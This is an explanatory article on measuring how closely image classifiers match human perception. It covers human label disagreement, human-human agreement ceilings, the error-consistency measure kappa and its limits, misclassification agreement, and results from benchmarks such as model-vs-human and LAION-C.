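CIFAR-10's labels nearly always match the most common human response, but other tests have labels that many people reject. Ying and colleagues asked 117 participants questions from nine standard tests for language models, on topics such as irony, dark humour, moral judgement and what characters in a story believe. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100. On average across the tests, 69.7% of individual responses agreed with the answer labelled correct.

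Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on whether a comment is supportive. Random answers about supportiveness would have agreed about a third of the time, because Ying and colleagues sorted those responses into three categories, although they put chance at 50% and describe the 45% as below it. The average counts individual responses, so it does not show that most people reject the label on 30% of the questions. Still, some labels do look wrong. Participants gave one comment labelled "unsupportive" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

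None of these benchmarks contains images, and Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so the 69.7% figure does not show how many ImageNet labels people would accept. Whether an animal in a photograph is a wolf or a dog does not depend on what people call it, but no similar fact settles whether a remark is supportive. Image labels still need to be checked against people's answers.

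A divided vote can reflect shared doubt or confident disagreement. On some questions, participants gathered at both ends of the scale and were confident in their answers. In the wolf example, a six-to-four vote could mean that all ten people were unsure, or that they formed two groups who were each certain. CIFAR-10H cannot distinguish these cases because it records only which label each person clicked. One way to tell them apart is to ask people how confident they are. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses questions about pictures, each answered by ten annotators who also said "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they were confident.

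### The human–human ceiling

If people disagree, no model can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare a model's agreement with people against the human–human ceiling, which is the level of agreement among people themselves. One way to calculate it is to average the agreement across every pair of people. The ten people in the wolf example form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on "dog" and 6 on "wolf", so the ceiling on this image is 21 out of 45, or 47%.

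A model that says "dog" agrees with six of the ten people, or 60%, which is above that ceiling. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with individuals more than they agree with one another, but this does not make it more human than they are. For a fair comparison, each person's answer should be scored in the same way as the model's. If the standard is the modal response, each person should be compared with the modal response of the others, which raises the ceiling on this image to 60%.

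The same issue arises with rankings and ratings. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates two bounds by predicting each participant's rankings from the group's average. The upper bound includes the participant's own responses in that average, which makes the prediction slightly too good, and the lower bound leaves them out.

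To estimate the reliability of average ratings, researchers often split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages across images. If this correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full group's average is $2r/(1+r)$. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root of this reliability as the highest correlation with people that a perfect model could be expected to reach. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes a further correction, which divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}$, where $\rho(m,m)$ and $\rho(h,h)$ are the split-half correlations of the model and of people, but it reports the uncorrected correlation with the human figure beside it as a ceiling.

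The ceiling also depends on how many people responded. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The standard formula then gives a maximum correlation of about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.67 with five and 0.94 with fifty. A model that reaches the ceiling in a study with few ratings per image may have matched only a rough estimate of what people think.

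For CIFAR-10H, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, report a cross-entropy of 0.55 between independent groups of human observers and treat this as the ceiling. Yet Wide ResNet scored 0.46 (lower is better) after ordinary training on labels, and the networks trained on votes scored as low as 0.26. This is probably because the groups' vote shares are noisy and cross-entropy severely penalises shares close to zero, so a network's smooth prediction can beat them. The 0.55 is a useful reference point, but a score below it does not show that a network has matched people.

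### Whose answers count

A claim that a model answers "as people do" is incomplete unless it specifies which people and under what conditions. Ying and colleagues urge researchers to state which population they want to model and whether they aim to reproduce a typical individual or the spread of answers across a group. A majority answer can hide a subgroup that consistently gives a different one.

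Annotators such as ImageNet's relabellers try to establish what an image shows, whereas people in experiments report what they see. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but most people read as a 1. An annotator who knew the writer's intention would label it 7, but a label meant to record how people see it should be 1.

Human answers also depend on expertise. Someone who has studied dog breeds for a year will give different answers from someone who has not. Novices are the better standard for a model of ordinary vision, but a model of how birdwatchers identify birds should be compared with birdwatchers. Mixing experts and novices can produce a distribution that describes neither group, with half the votes on the right species and the rest spread over guesses.

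Viewing time also changes the task. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image to their observers for 200 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to move the eyes and look again. CIFAR-10H's workers could look for as long as they liked. A short glance is closer to the single pass that a typical classifier makes through an image, which is a reason to prefer it when comparing people with models. But people outside a laboratory normally look for longer, and a second look probably corrects some of the mistakes they make at a glance. A model that resembles people in the short test might therefore not resemble them when they have time to study the picture.

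The answers people can choose from also affect the result. Workers on CIFAR-10H had to choose one of ten classes even if they had no idea what a blurred image showed. If they could have answered freely, some might have said "animal" or "I can't tell".

### Lapses and ignorance

Critics can object that human answers are a poor standard because they contain uninteresting mistakes. People click the wrong button, stop paying attention or have never heard of the animal in the picture. Scoring a model against such answers would reward it for copying these mistakes.

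The usual reply is that repeated measurement separates random errors from systematic ones. A slip of the hand is unlikely to recur when the same person sees the image again, and different people make such slips on different images. If two independent groups both split six to four over the wolf photograph but agree about nearly all the other wolf photographs, the split must have something to do with that photograph. Such an error is a fact about how people respond, whether or not a model should copy it.

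This reply works well for modal responses, because a few stray clicks rarely change the most common answer, but less well for distributions. Suppose that people click at random on 5% of trials and otherwise always recognise a clear picture of a ship. With ten classes, 4.5% of the votes will be wrong, and collecting more votes will measure that share more precisely but not reduce it. A model that gives "ship" a probability of 99.99% and divides the rest equally among the other classes would then have a cross-entropy of 0.51, compared with 0.28 for a model that reproduced the lapses exactly. Some of the improvement from training on CIFAR-10H's votes could therefore come from learning how often workers clicked carelessly. The attention checks removed the most careless workers, but a worker could miss two out of ten and stay in the data.

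Researchers can estimate the lapse rate from the obvious images and subtract its effect if lapses are random, but they may not be. A bored worker might choose a favourite class when in doubt, or always click the nearest button, which is why Peterson and colleagues shuffled the labels. Showing the same person an image twice helps to detect inconsistency, but the person may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. Ying and colleagues add that people can disagree because they have understood the question differently, and repeating the images would not remove such disagreement.

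Ignorance is a harder problem because it is systematic. If most people shown the sidewinder from Utah guess "viper", asking a thousand more will only give a more exact estimate of how many do. The responses alone cannot show whether people failed to see the difference between the two snakes or saw it but did not know the names. A model that answers "sidewinder" might therefore differ from them in vision or only in vocabulary. Asking people whether two photographs show the same kind of snake, without requiring a name, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The other remedy is to use only categories that everyone knows, as CIFAR-10H does, but this leaves out the snake species and dog breeds that make up so much of ImageNet.

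## Why equal accuracy leaves the pattern of errors open

Two observers, whether people or models, can have the same accuracy but get different images wrong. In the 1960s, David Green, who studied hearing, argued that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli. He expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models once they improved. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied this idea to image classifiers with a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa).

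### Agreement beyond chance

For this measure, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images on which they agree, and it is high for any two accurate observers. In Athreya and Malladi's example, two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated still agree on 90.5% of images.

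Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance. If observer $i$ has accuracy $p_i$ and observer $j$ has accuracy $p_j$, and their errors are independent, both are right on a share $p_ip_j$ of the images and both are wrong on a share $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. The expected agreement and κ are then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_ip_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

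The denominator is the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to measure how well two raters agree.

Suppose two observers each get 900 of 1,000 images right, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. The table shows how κ depends on the number of errors they share.

| Shared errors | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
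|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 810 | 180 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 55 | 855 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

By chance alone, the two observers would share ten errors on average, because the second observer gets 10% of all images wrong and so would miss about ten of the 100 images that the first observer got wrong. All four pairs have the same two accuracies.

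Athreya and Malladi rewrite the formula in a way that makes its meaning clearer. Let $m$ be 1 on images the model gets right and 0 on the others, and let $h$ be the share of people who get each image right. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,h)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where the covariance is positive if the model tends to be right on the images that most people get right. The model's accuracy fixes only the average of $m$. It does not fix which images the model finds hard.

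### Unequal accuracies

κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. Suppose a person gets 900 of the 1,000 images right and a model gets 990 right, and the person also misses all ten images that the model misses. The model's errors could not overlap more with the person's. The two agree on 910 images, and the expected agreement is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.892$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.910 - 0.892}{1 - 0.892} \approx 0.17.$$

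The 90 images that only the person misses count as disagreements, and they follow from the accuracies alone. In general, observed agreement cannot exceed $1 - |p_i - p_j|$ or fall below $|p_i + p_j - 1|$. Substituting the upper limit into the formula gives

$$\kappa_{\max} = 1 - \frac{|p_i - p_j|}{p_i + p_j - 2p_ip_j}.$$

κ can reach 1 only if the accuracies are equal, and −1 only if both are 50%.

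The highest possible κ depends on the two accuracies themselves as well as the gap between them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that κ can never exceed $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$ when the accuracies differ by $d$. For a gap of nine percentage points this is 0.82, but κ can get that high only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. If the accuracies are 90% and 99%, κ can be at most 0.17.

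Unequal accuracies can severely limit κ in real experiments. In one test in *Beyond accuracy*, ten people named objects in line drawings and were right 87% of the time on average, while the network ResNet-50 was right 14% of the time. With those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.05. Two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, which allows a higher κ between them. Part of the gap between human–model κ and human–human κ may therefore come from accuracy alone.

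One possible remedy is to divide κ by its maximum, which would turn 0.17 into 1 for the person and the model above. But when the maximum is 0.05, this also multiplies any sampling error by 20. It is safer to choose images on which people and models have similar accuracies, though this is difficult when many models are tested on the same images.

### κ as a share of copied responses

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete interpretation. Imagine that the second observer copies the first observer's result on a share $p$ of the images, being right where the first is right and wrong where the first is wrong. On the remaining images the second observer is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the first. They always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the others, so

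$$c_{\text{obs}} = p + (1-p)\,c_{\text{exp}},$$

and putting this into the formula for κ gives $\kappa = p$. In the table, κ = 0.5 corresponds to copying half of the results. The second observer copies 50 of the first observer's 100 errors and gets five of the other 50 wrong by chance, which makes 55.

This describes how strong the overlap is, without implying that anyone really copies. It also has no meaning when κ is negative, and it needs a correction when the accuracies differ. If $a$ is the accuracy of the observer whose results the other copies, and $b$ is the overall accuracy of the copier, then

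$$\kappa = p \cdot \frac{2a(1-a)}{a + b - 2ab}.$$

The correction depends on whether the model copies the person or the person copies the model. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 99%, κ would be 0.17 if the model copied 10% of the person's results and was otherwise always right. κ would also be 0.17 if the person copied 91% of the model's results and was otherwise always wrong.

The correction is unnecessary if the two accuracies are equal, or if the observer being copied is right on exactly half of the images. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using images that people get right half of the time, so that κ equals the share of people's results that a model copied, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove its upper limit. If a person was wrong on half of the images, a model with 99% accuracy could have copied at most 2% of that person's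 results, so κ could not exceed 0.02.

### Few images and few errors

When errors are rare, κ depends on very few images. Two observers who are each right on 198 of 200 images make two errors each. κ is 1 if they share both errors, 0.49 if they share one and −0.01 if they share none, so one careless response can halve it. If only one observer makes no errors, κ is zero. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. But when two observers each get 75% of 1,000 images right, one more shared error raises κ by only about 0.005.

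Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in a measured κ. From the $N$ images in a test, they draw $N$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw. They keep the two observers' results for each image together and calculate κ for the new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. For the pair with 55 shared errors in 1,000 images, the interval is about 0.4 to 0.6. With 100 images and the same proportions, it would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

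In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. That is large compared with reported values. For example, in *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted images, κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Bootstrapping also gives values that are too low when there are few images and accuracy is close to 100%, because in some samples one observer has no errors and κ drops to zero. As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. An accuracy of 50% would make κ easiest to interpret, but they suggest a higher one partly because people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

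They also recalculated the earlier comparison of 52 models with human observers. Each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, but the overall order was more stable. Its rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.88 across the bootstrap samples, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally close to people. The models classify the same images, so an unusually hard sample can affect both in the same way. Athreya and Malladi point out that bootstrapping the difference between the models gives a tighter interval. Resampling images also does not account for uncertainty from the choice of observers. In the silhouette experiment that Athreya and Malladi used, κ between pairs of the ten observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so ten other people might have given a somewhat different ceiling.

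Checking whether κ is above zero requires a different simulation. Geirhos and colleagues generated about 88 million results from pairs of observers with independent errors, to find how large κ can get by chance at each level of expected agreement. They did this partly because many publications had used an incorrect confidence interval for Cohen's kappa.

### Wrong labels and impossible images

κ is calculated from right and wrong answers, so it also depends on the labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images have a wrong label, and that a person and a model always name the object in those images correctly. Both count as wrong on all 100. On the other 900 images, each makes errors 5% of the time, independently of the other.

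Both are right on $900 \times 0.95^2 \approx 812$ images. Both count as wrong on the 100 mislabelled images and, by chance, on about two others. Observed agreement is 0.9145. Each has a recorded accuracy of 85.5%, so expected agreement is 0.752, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9145 - 0.752}{1 - 0.752} \approx 0.66.$$

This would look like strong evidence that the two find the same images hard, although they share no difficulty beyond chance and κ would be zero with correct labels.

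A model trained on ImageNet may instead repeat the wrong label, as EVA-02 did on about 60% of these images. The next table changes only how often the model does this.

| Wrong labels the model repeats | Person's recorded accuracy | Model's recorded accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.66 |
| 60 of 100 | 85.5% | 91.5% | 0.29 |
| 100 of 100 | 85.5% | 95.5% | −0.05 |

The model that names all the mislabelled objects as the person does gets the highest κ, but only because the labels are wrong.

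Images that nobody could recognise have the same effect. If the 100 images were correctly labelled but completely black, κ would again be about 0.66. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) examines this problem in comparisons between networks, where images that every model gets right or every model gets wrong hide the differences between the models. The two problems overlap on ImageNet, where most of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed are mislabelled.

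Mixing easy and hard conditions can also raise κ. Suppose two observers are each right on 98% of clear photographs and 30% of heavily distorted ones, with independent errors within each group. κ is zero within each group, but 0.50 for a test with equal numbers of both. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates κ separately for each type and strength of distortion, and leaves out distortions so strong that people can only guess.

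People in the *Beyond accuracy* experiments chose from 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair, which helps with doubtful labels. The networks had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities over the classes in each category. Qian and colleagues found that this conversion made the networks favour some categories over others, which raised κ between them. Suppose a test has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and two observers both tend to say "dog" when in doubt. If each is right on 95% of the dogs and 55% of the cats, and their errors are otherwise independent, κ is 0.21. If each were right on 75% of both, κ would be zero. The shared preference makes their answers more similar, but it does not show that they find the same individual pictures hard.

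### Which wrong answer

κ treats all errors as equal. If a person and a model both fail on a picture of a cat, it makes no difference whether both say "dog" or one says "dog" and the other "oven". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) compares this with marking an exam, where the wrong answers that two students have in common can reveal more about how they reached them than their scores do.

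That paper proposes a measure called misclassification agreement (MA), which uses only the images that both observers get wrong. If $\tilde p_o$ is the share of these images on which they give the same wrong answer, and $\tilde p_e$ is the share expected by chance from how often each observer uses each answer, then

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde p_o - \tilde p_e}{1 - \tilde p_e}.$$

Suppose each member of the pair with 55 shared errors spreads its wrong answers evenly over five names, so that $\tilde p_e$ is 0.2. If they give the same wrong name on 33 of the 55 images, $\tilde p_o$ is 0.6 and MA is 0.5. If they do so on only 11, MA falls to zero, although κ is 0.5 in both cases.

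Researchers have developed similar measures for language models answering multiple-choice questions. CAPA, from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), measures how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and adjusts for chance using their accuracies and the number of options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. The table applies these measures to the same pair of observers, assuming 16 possible answers. The last column omits the chance correction.

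| Same wrong name, out of 55 shared errors | κ | MA | CAPA | Same wrong name, as a share of images that at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 55 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.52 | 38% |

MA separates the three cases most clearly, but it doesn't measure how many errors the observers share. Two observers who shared only five errors could still have an MA of 1, so MA is best reported together with κ. It also requires many images, because accurate observers share few errors.

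Another limitation of MA is that its chance correction does not account for the true category. If two observers answer "dog" for every cat they both misclassify, and "car" for every truck they both misclassify, MA will be high even if they only know which categories look alike. To show that they see something similar in a particular cat, a researcher would have to compare their answers within each category.

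Class-level error divergence, which Xu and colleagues also use, measures how much observers differ in the way their wrong answers are distributed within each true category, such as the share of misidentified cats that they call dogs. A larger value means a greater difference. Because the measure does not match answers image by image, it can be used even when observers saw different images, for example to compare mistakes made on blurred photographs with mistakes made on noisy ones.

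κ and MA do come apart in practice. Xu and colleagues found that when they reduced the contrast of photographs, people agreed strongly about which ones they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong names for the rest. The likely reason is that a nearly uniform grey picture gives no hint of any particular wrong answer. Under one distortion that disarranges the details of an image, people agreed less about which images were hard, but those who failed on the same image often gave the same wrong name.

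### From errors to strategy

A strategy is the procedure an observer uses to get from image to answer. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two observers who share a strategy must make consistent errors, so zero error consistency implies different strategies. But they say consistent errors are not enough to show that two observers share a strategy.

Random slips can make two people's errors differ even when they use the same strategy, so the necessity claim is false as stated. Suppose their strategy gives the right answer on all 1,000 images, but each person presses the wrong button on a random 10% of trials. Their κ will be about zero. If instead the strategy fails on 50 images and each person makes another 50 errors by slipping, κ will be about 0.47. Qian and colleagues note a similar problem with their own measure, which correlates how strongly two observers lean towards one category on each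 image. Noise lowers this correlation even when the internal representations are identical. They estimate the effect by splitting the recorded neurons or network units into halves and checking how well the halves agree. In an experiment on people, showing the same images twice would allow a similar estimate.

The human–human ceiling partly addresses this problem. If people agree with one another well above chance, their errors cannot all be slips, so slips alone cannot explain a model's κ of zero. This check is weaker when people have plenty of time to look. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that people then make fewer mistakes, and that a larger share of them come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand.

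The claim also fails when accuracy is unequal. Suppose someone classifies a set of images after a brief glance and gets 90% right, then classifies them again in better light and gets them all right. Their strategy may be the same both times, but κ between the sessions is exactly zero because the second contains no errors. If they got 99% right the second time, κ could be at most 0.17. The near-zero values on line drawings are therefore weak evidence about strategy. The accuracy gap is much more striking, since ResNet-50 failed on 86% of drawings that people mostly recognised, but it can be found without κ.

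Differences in the input can also affect how closely a network's errors match people's. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images without changing the network, its error consistency with people (κ) rose from 0.28 to 0.37. They argue that the blur approximates what the eye and the first stages of visual processing remove when someone sees an image for 200 milliseconds. On this view, part of the mismatch arose because the network received fine detail that people did not. Whether that counts as a difference in strategy depends on whether the strategy includes the eye's blurring. If it starts only with the signal that reaches the brain, a person can use the same strategy with and without glasses and still make different errors.

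The necessity claim does hold in a narrower form. Two observers who receive the same input and follow the same procedure without random variation must make the same errors. If their errors differ reliably, something between the image and the answer must differ too. A researcher can attribute that difference to strategy only after ruling out slips, poorer input and a different understanding of the categories. A low κ is much better evidence of different strategies when the observers have similar accuracies and the images are ones on which people agree well with one another.

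The claim that consistent errors are not sufficient to show that two systems use the same procedure is easier to defend. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways of sorting a list. Quicksort repeatedly divides the list into values above and below a chosen one, while Mergesort sorts short stretches and then combines them. Their outputs are always identical, so nobody can tell from a sorted list which procedure produced it.

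The example slightly understates what error analysis can show, because Quicksort and Mergesort always succeed and leave no errors to compare. If someone stopped them halfway, Quicksort would leave groups of low and high values, and Mergesort would leave short ordered stretches. Distorted images similarly make observers fail in ways that may reveal how they recognise objects. If two observers agree across many kinds of distortion, including on the wrong names, a shared strategy is more plausible than if they agree on only one kind.

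Observers can make the same errors because of the images, even if they rely on different features. Xu and colleagues suggest that some mildly distorted photographs contain a misleading cue that draws many observers to the same wrong answer. If blur makes a cat look like a dog in both outline and fur, an observer who relies on outline and one who relies on fur will both say "dog". Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that some networks that rely heavily on texture match people fairly well on mildly distorted images because shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so using either can lead to the same answer.

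## Whether more accurate models make more human errors

Since 2018, researchers have looked for a rise in error consistency between models and people (κ) as models become more accurate, and have found it only for some kinds of image and some kinds of model. If accuracy were a good stand-in for human-likeness, the rise would be general. Unequal accuracies also limit κ, so it will tend to fall somewhat when a model becomes more accurate than people.

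### Hard objects and hard pictures

Many early studies compared which objects observers confuse with one another, rather than which images they get wrong. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) compared both in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, a study of people, monkeys and neural networks. They collected over a million responses from 1,472 people and five macaque monkeys to 2,400 images of 24 objects. Each trial offered a choice between two of the objects, which form 276 possible pairs.

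The networks predicted well which objects people and monkeys would confuse, but not which individual images they would find difficult. Neither simple properties of the images nor simple changes to the networks accounted for this failure. A network can learn that dogs look more like bears than like trucks and still misclassify different photographs of dogs than people do.

Geirhos and colleagues considered this image-by-image comparison an important step, but objected that it pooled participants' responses before making any comparison. A human–human ceiling for κ requires a measure of how closely one person's errors match another's. A pooled score does not provide this because it measures how hard an image is for the group.

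### Sixteen networks on four kinds of image

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. All were trained on ImageNet, and they ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to much more accurate successors. The researchers calculated κ between each network and each person, then checked whether κ rose with the network's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

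| Images | People | Trend in κ as ImageNet accuracy rises | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 10 | upward | 25% |
| Line drawings | 10 | none detectable | 0.3% |
| Cue-conflict images | 10 | none detectable | 0.1% |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 2 | downward | 21% |

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the shape counts as the right answer. There were 1,280 of these images, compared with 160 silhouettes and 160 line drawings.

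The upward trend on silhouettes is the best evidence here that more accurate networks make more human-like errors, but it could also come from the narrowing gap in accuracy between networks and people. People were right on 75% of the silhouettes and the networks on 54% on average, which limits κ to about 0.56. A better network can raise that limit by closing the gap. The downward trend on ordinary photographs is also weak evidence, since it involves only two people, and both people and networks were right about 96% of the time. The statistical tests make both trends look more certain than they are because they treat every pairing of a network with a person as a separate observation, so 16 networks and ten people count as 160 observations.

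The flat results have a similar weakness. On line drawings, the networks were so much less accurate than people that κ could hardly rise. On cue-conflict images, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, which lowers their accuracy and probably limits κ as well. The results rule out the idea that errors steadily became more like people's over eight years of better ImageNet scores, but the differences in accuracy may have hidden a weaker relation.

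Building a network to resemble the brain did not make its errors more human either. Like the brain, CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which process a signal repeatedly instead of in a single pass. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in monkeys, and its developers called it the best current model of the part of the brain that recognises objects. On cue-conflict images, its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and 0.080 for AlexNet. The κ between people was 0.331, and the κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711.

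CORnet-S had done well on the error analysis that Rajalingham and colleagues introduced, so a network can score well on pooled errors and still match individual people poorly. The comparison with ResNet-50 is firmer than the one with people, because the two networks classified the same images and were equally far from human accuracy. Recurrence did not noticeably change which images CORnet-S got wrong, whatever else it added.

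In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network of a different design. Part of this agreement probably comes from converting 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, which Qian and colleagues found raises κ between networks. Still, designs that researchers had treated as rivals clearly failed on much the same pictures, and these were mostly different from the ones people failed on.

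### Larger training sets

The sixteen networks differed in design but had all learned from the same 1.2 million photographs. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested models that had learned in other ways and from up to a billion images. Their benchmark, model-vs-human, contains 17 sets of altered images. Five sets use a single change, such as turning photographs into sketches, and twelve use a distortion such as noise or blur at increasing strengths. Ninety observers gave 85,120 responses. A model's overall κ is an average over observers, then over distortion strengths, then over the 17 sets.

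By then, the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but none matched people in κ. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, came closest. Its accuracy on the altered images was just below people's.

Two other models show how loosely accuracy and κ were connected. Noisy Student, trained with about 300 million images, was the most accurate of the 52 models on the altered images, yet its κ was among the ten lowest. A version of ResNet-50 trained with strong adversarial attacks was one of the ten least accurate models but had the fifth-highest κ.

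Noisy Student's low κ may partly reflect its accuracy, which was higher than people's. Wolff and colleagues later found that CLIP-type models tend to have their highest κ when their accuracy on these images equals people's, which would also favour CLIP itself. But accuracy cannot explain why an inaccurate, adversarially trained ResNet-50 had such a high κ. Something about adversarial training seems to have made its errors more like people's.

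Models trained on more data often had higher κ. A ResNet-50 variant trained on 14 million images ranked fourth, well above the ordinary ResNet-50. But two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, ranked lower when trained on 14 million images than when trained on fewer. Geirhos and colleagues claimed only that more data narrows the gap in many cases. The models with the most data also differed in design and training task, so their ranking cannot show how much the data alone contributed.

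### Which differences survive

Many models in that ranking differ only slightly in score, and the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. Large differences, such as the one between Noisy Student and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, are a safer basis for conclusions than the order of the top five. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the benchmark, they still found its main result, that people were more consistent with one another than any model was with them.

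The uncertainty is even larger for a single type of distortion, because each strength of a distortion has only 160 to 640 images. CLIP's κ with people was significantly above zero in most conditions but not all.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, which uses these human responses for part of its ranking. A CLIP model was again first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals behind these rankings are estimates, because Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers and the researchers had to simulate them.

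Klein and colleagues' re-analysis accounted for sampling error but did not adjust for differences in accuracy. They considered dropping the conditions where accuracy differed most, but decided against it because each model would then have been tested on a different set of conditions. The gap between people and models in the 2021 data is therefore statistically reliable, but an unknown part of it comes from how many errors each makes rather than which ones.

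### Better than people on new distortions

Models trained on images from the web have seen a lot of blur and noise, so high accuracy on the older distortions may only reflect familiarity with them. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from them. Each distortion has five strengths, and at the hardest, accuracy falls to chance for either people or a standard vision transformer.

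Nineteen students each classified 600 images into 16 categories, under two of the six distortions. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best of the 18 models with detailed results.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Shifted and discoloured strips | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Bent vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
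| Checkerboard of light and dark | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Pasted image patches | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions and scored far higher on the other three. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% across all six, less than half the average person's 47.0%. The most accurate model, from a family of vision transformers called EVA, averaged 67.5%.

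κ did not show comparable progress. *LAION-C* gives the range of κ between models and people as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another, and observes that it matches the range for older models on older images. Its conclusion is that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The data support this less firmly than they support the result on accuracy. Every student saw different pictures, so there is only one human response per image and no way to measure κ between people. A κ of 0.4 might therefore be close to the level of agreement between people or far below it. The models' high accuracy also limits κ. On the checkerboard images, accuracies of 98.6% and 53.1% allow a κ of at most 0.03, even if the errors overlap as much as possible. But the test also mixes nearly clear images with unrecognisable ones, which can raise κ.

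When shapes cover most of an object, the best model names it correctly twice as often as the best person does. The model must be using information in those pictures that people miss or do not use. On the distortions where models are far ahead of people, greater accuracy has therefore made their performance less like people's.

### Equal difficulty for people

Averaging over mild and severe distortions can hide differences between models. In March 2026 Xu and colleagues went back to the model-vs-human data and sorted the distortions by how hard they were for people. A given amount of blur and a given loss of contrast have no common unit, but each reduces people's accuracy by a measurable amount. If $a$ is a person's accuracy, let $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The difficulty score of a distortion is then

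$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}},$$

where the bars mark averages over people and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the standard deviation of $l$ on undistorted images. The average of $l$ on undistorted images was 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that brought people down to 70% would therefore score about −4.6, and one that brought them down to 50% about −7.6.

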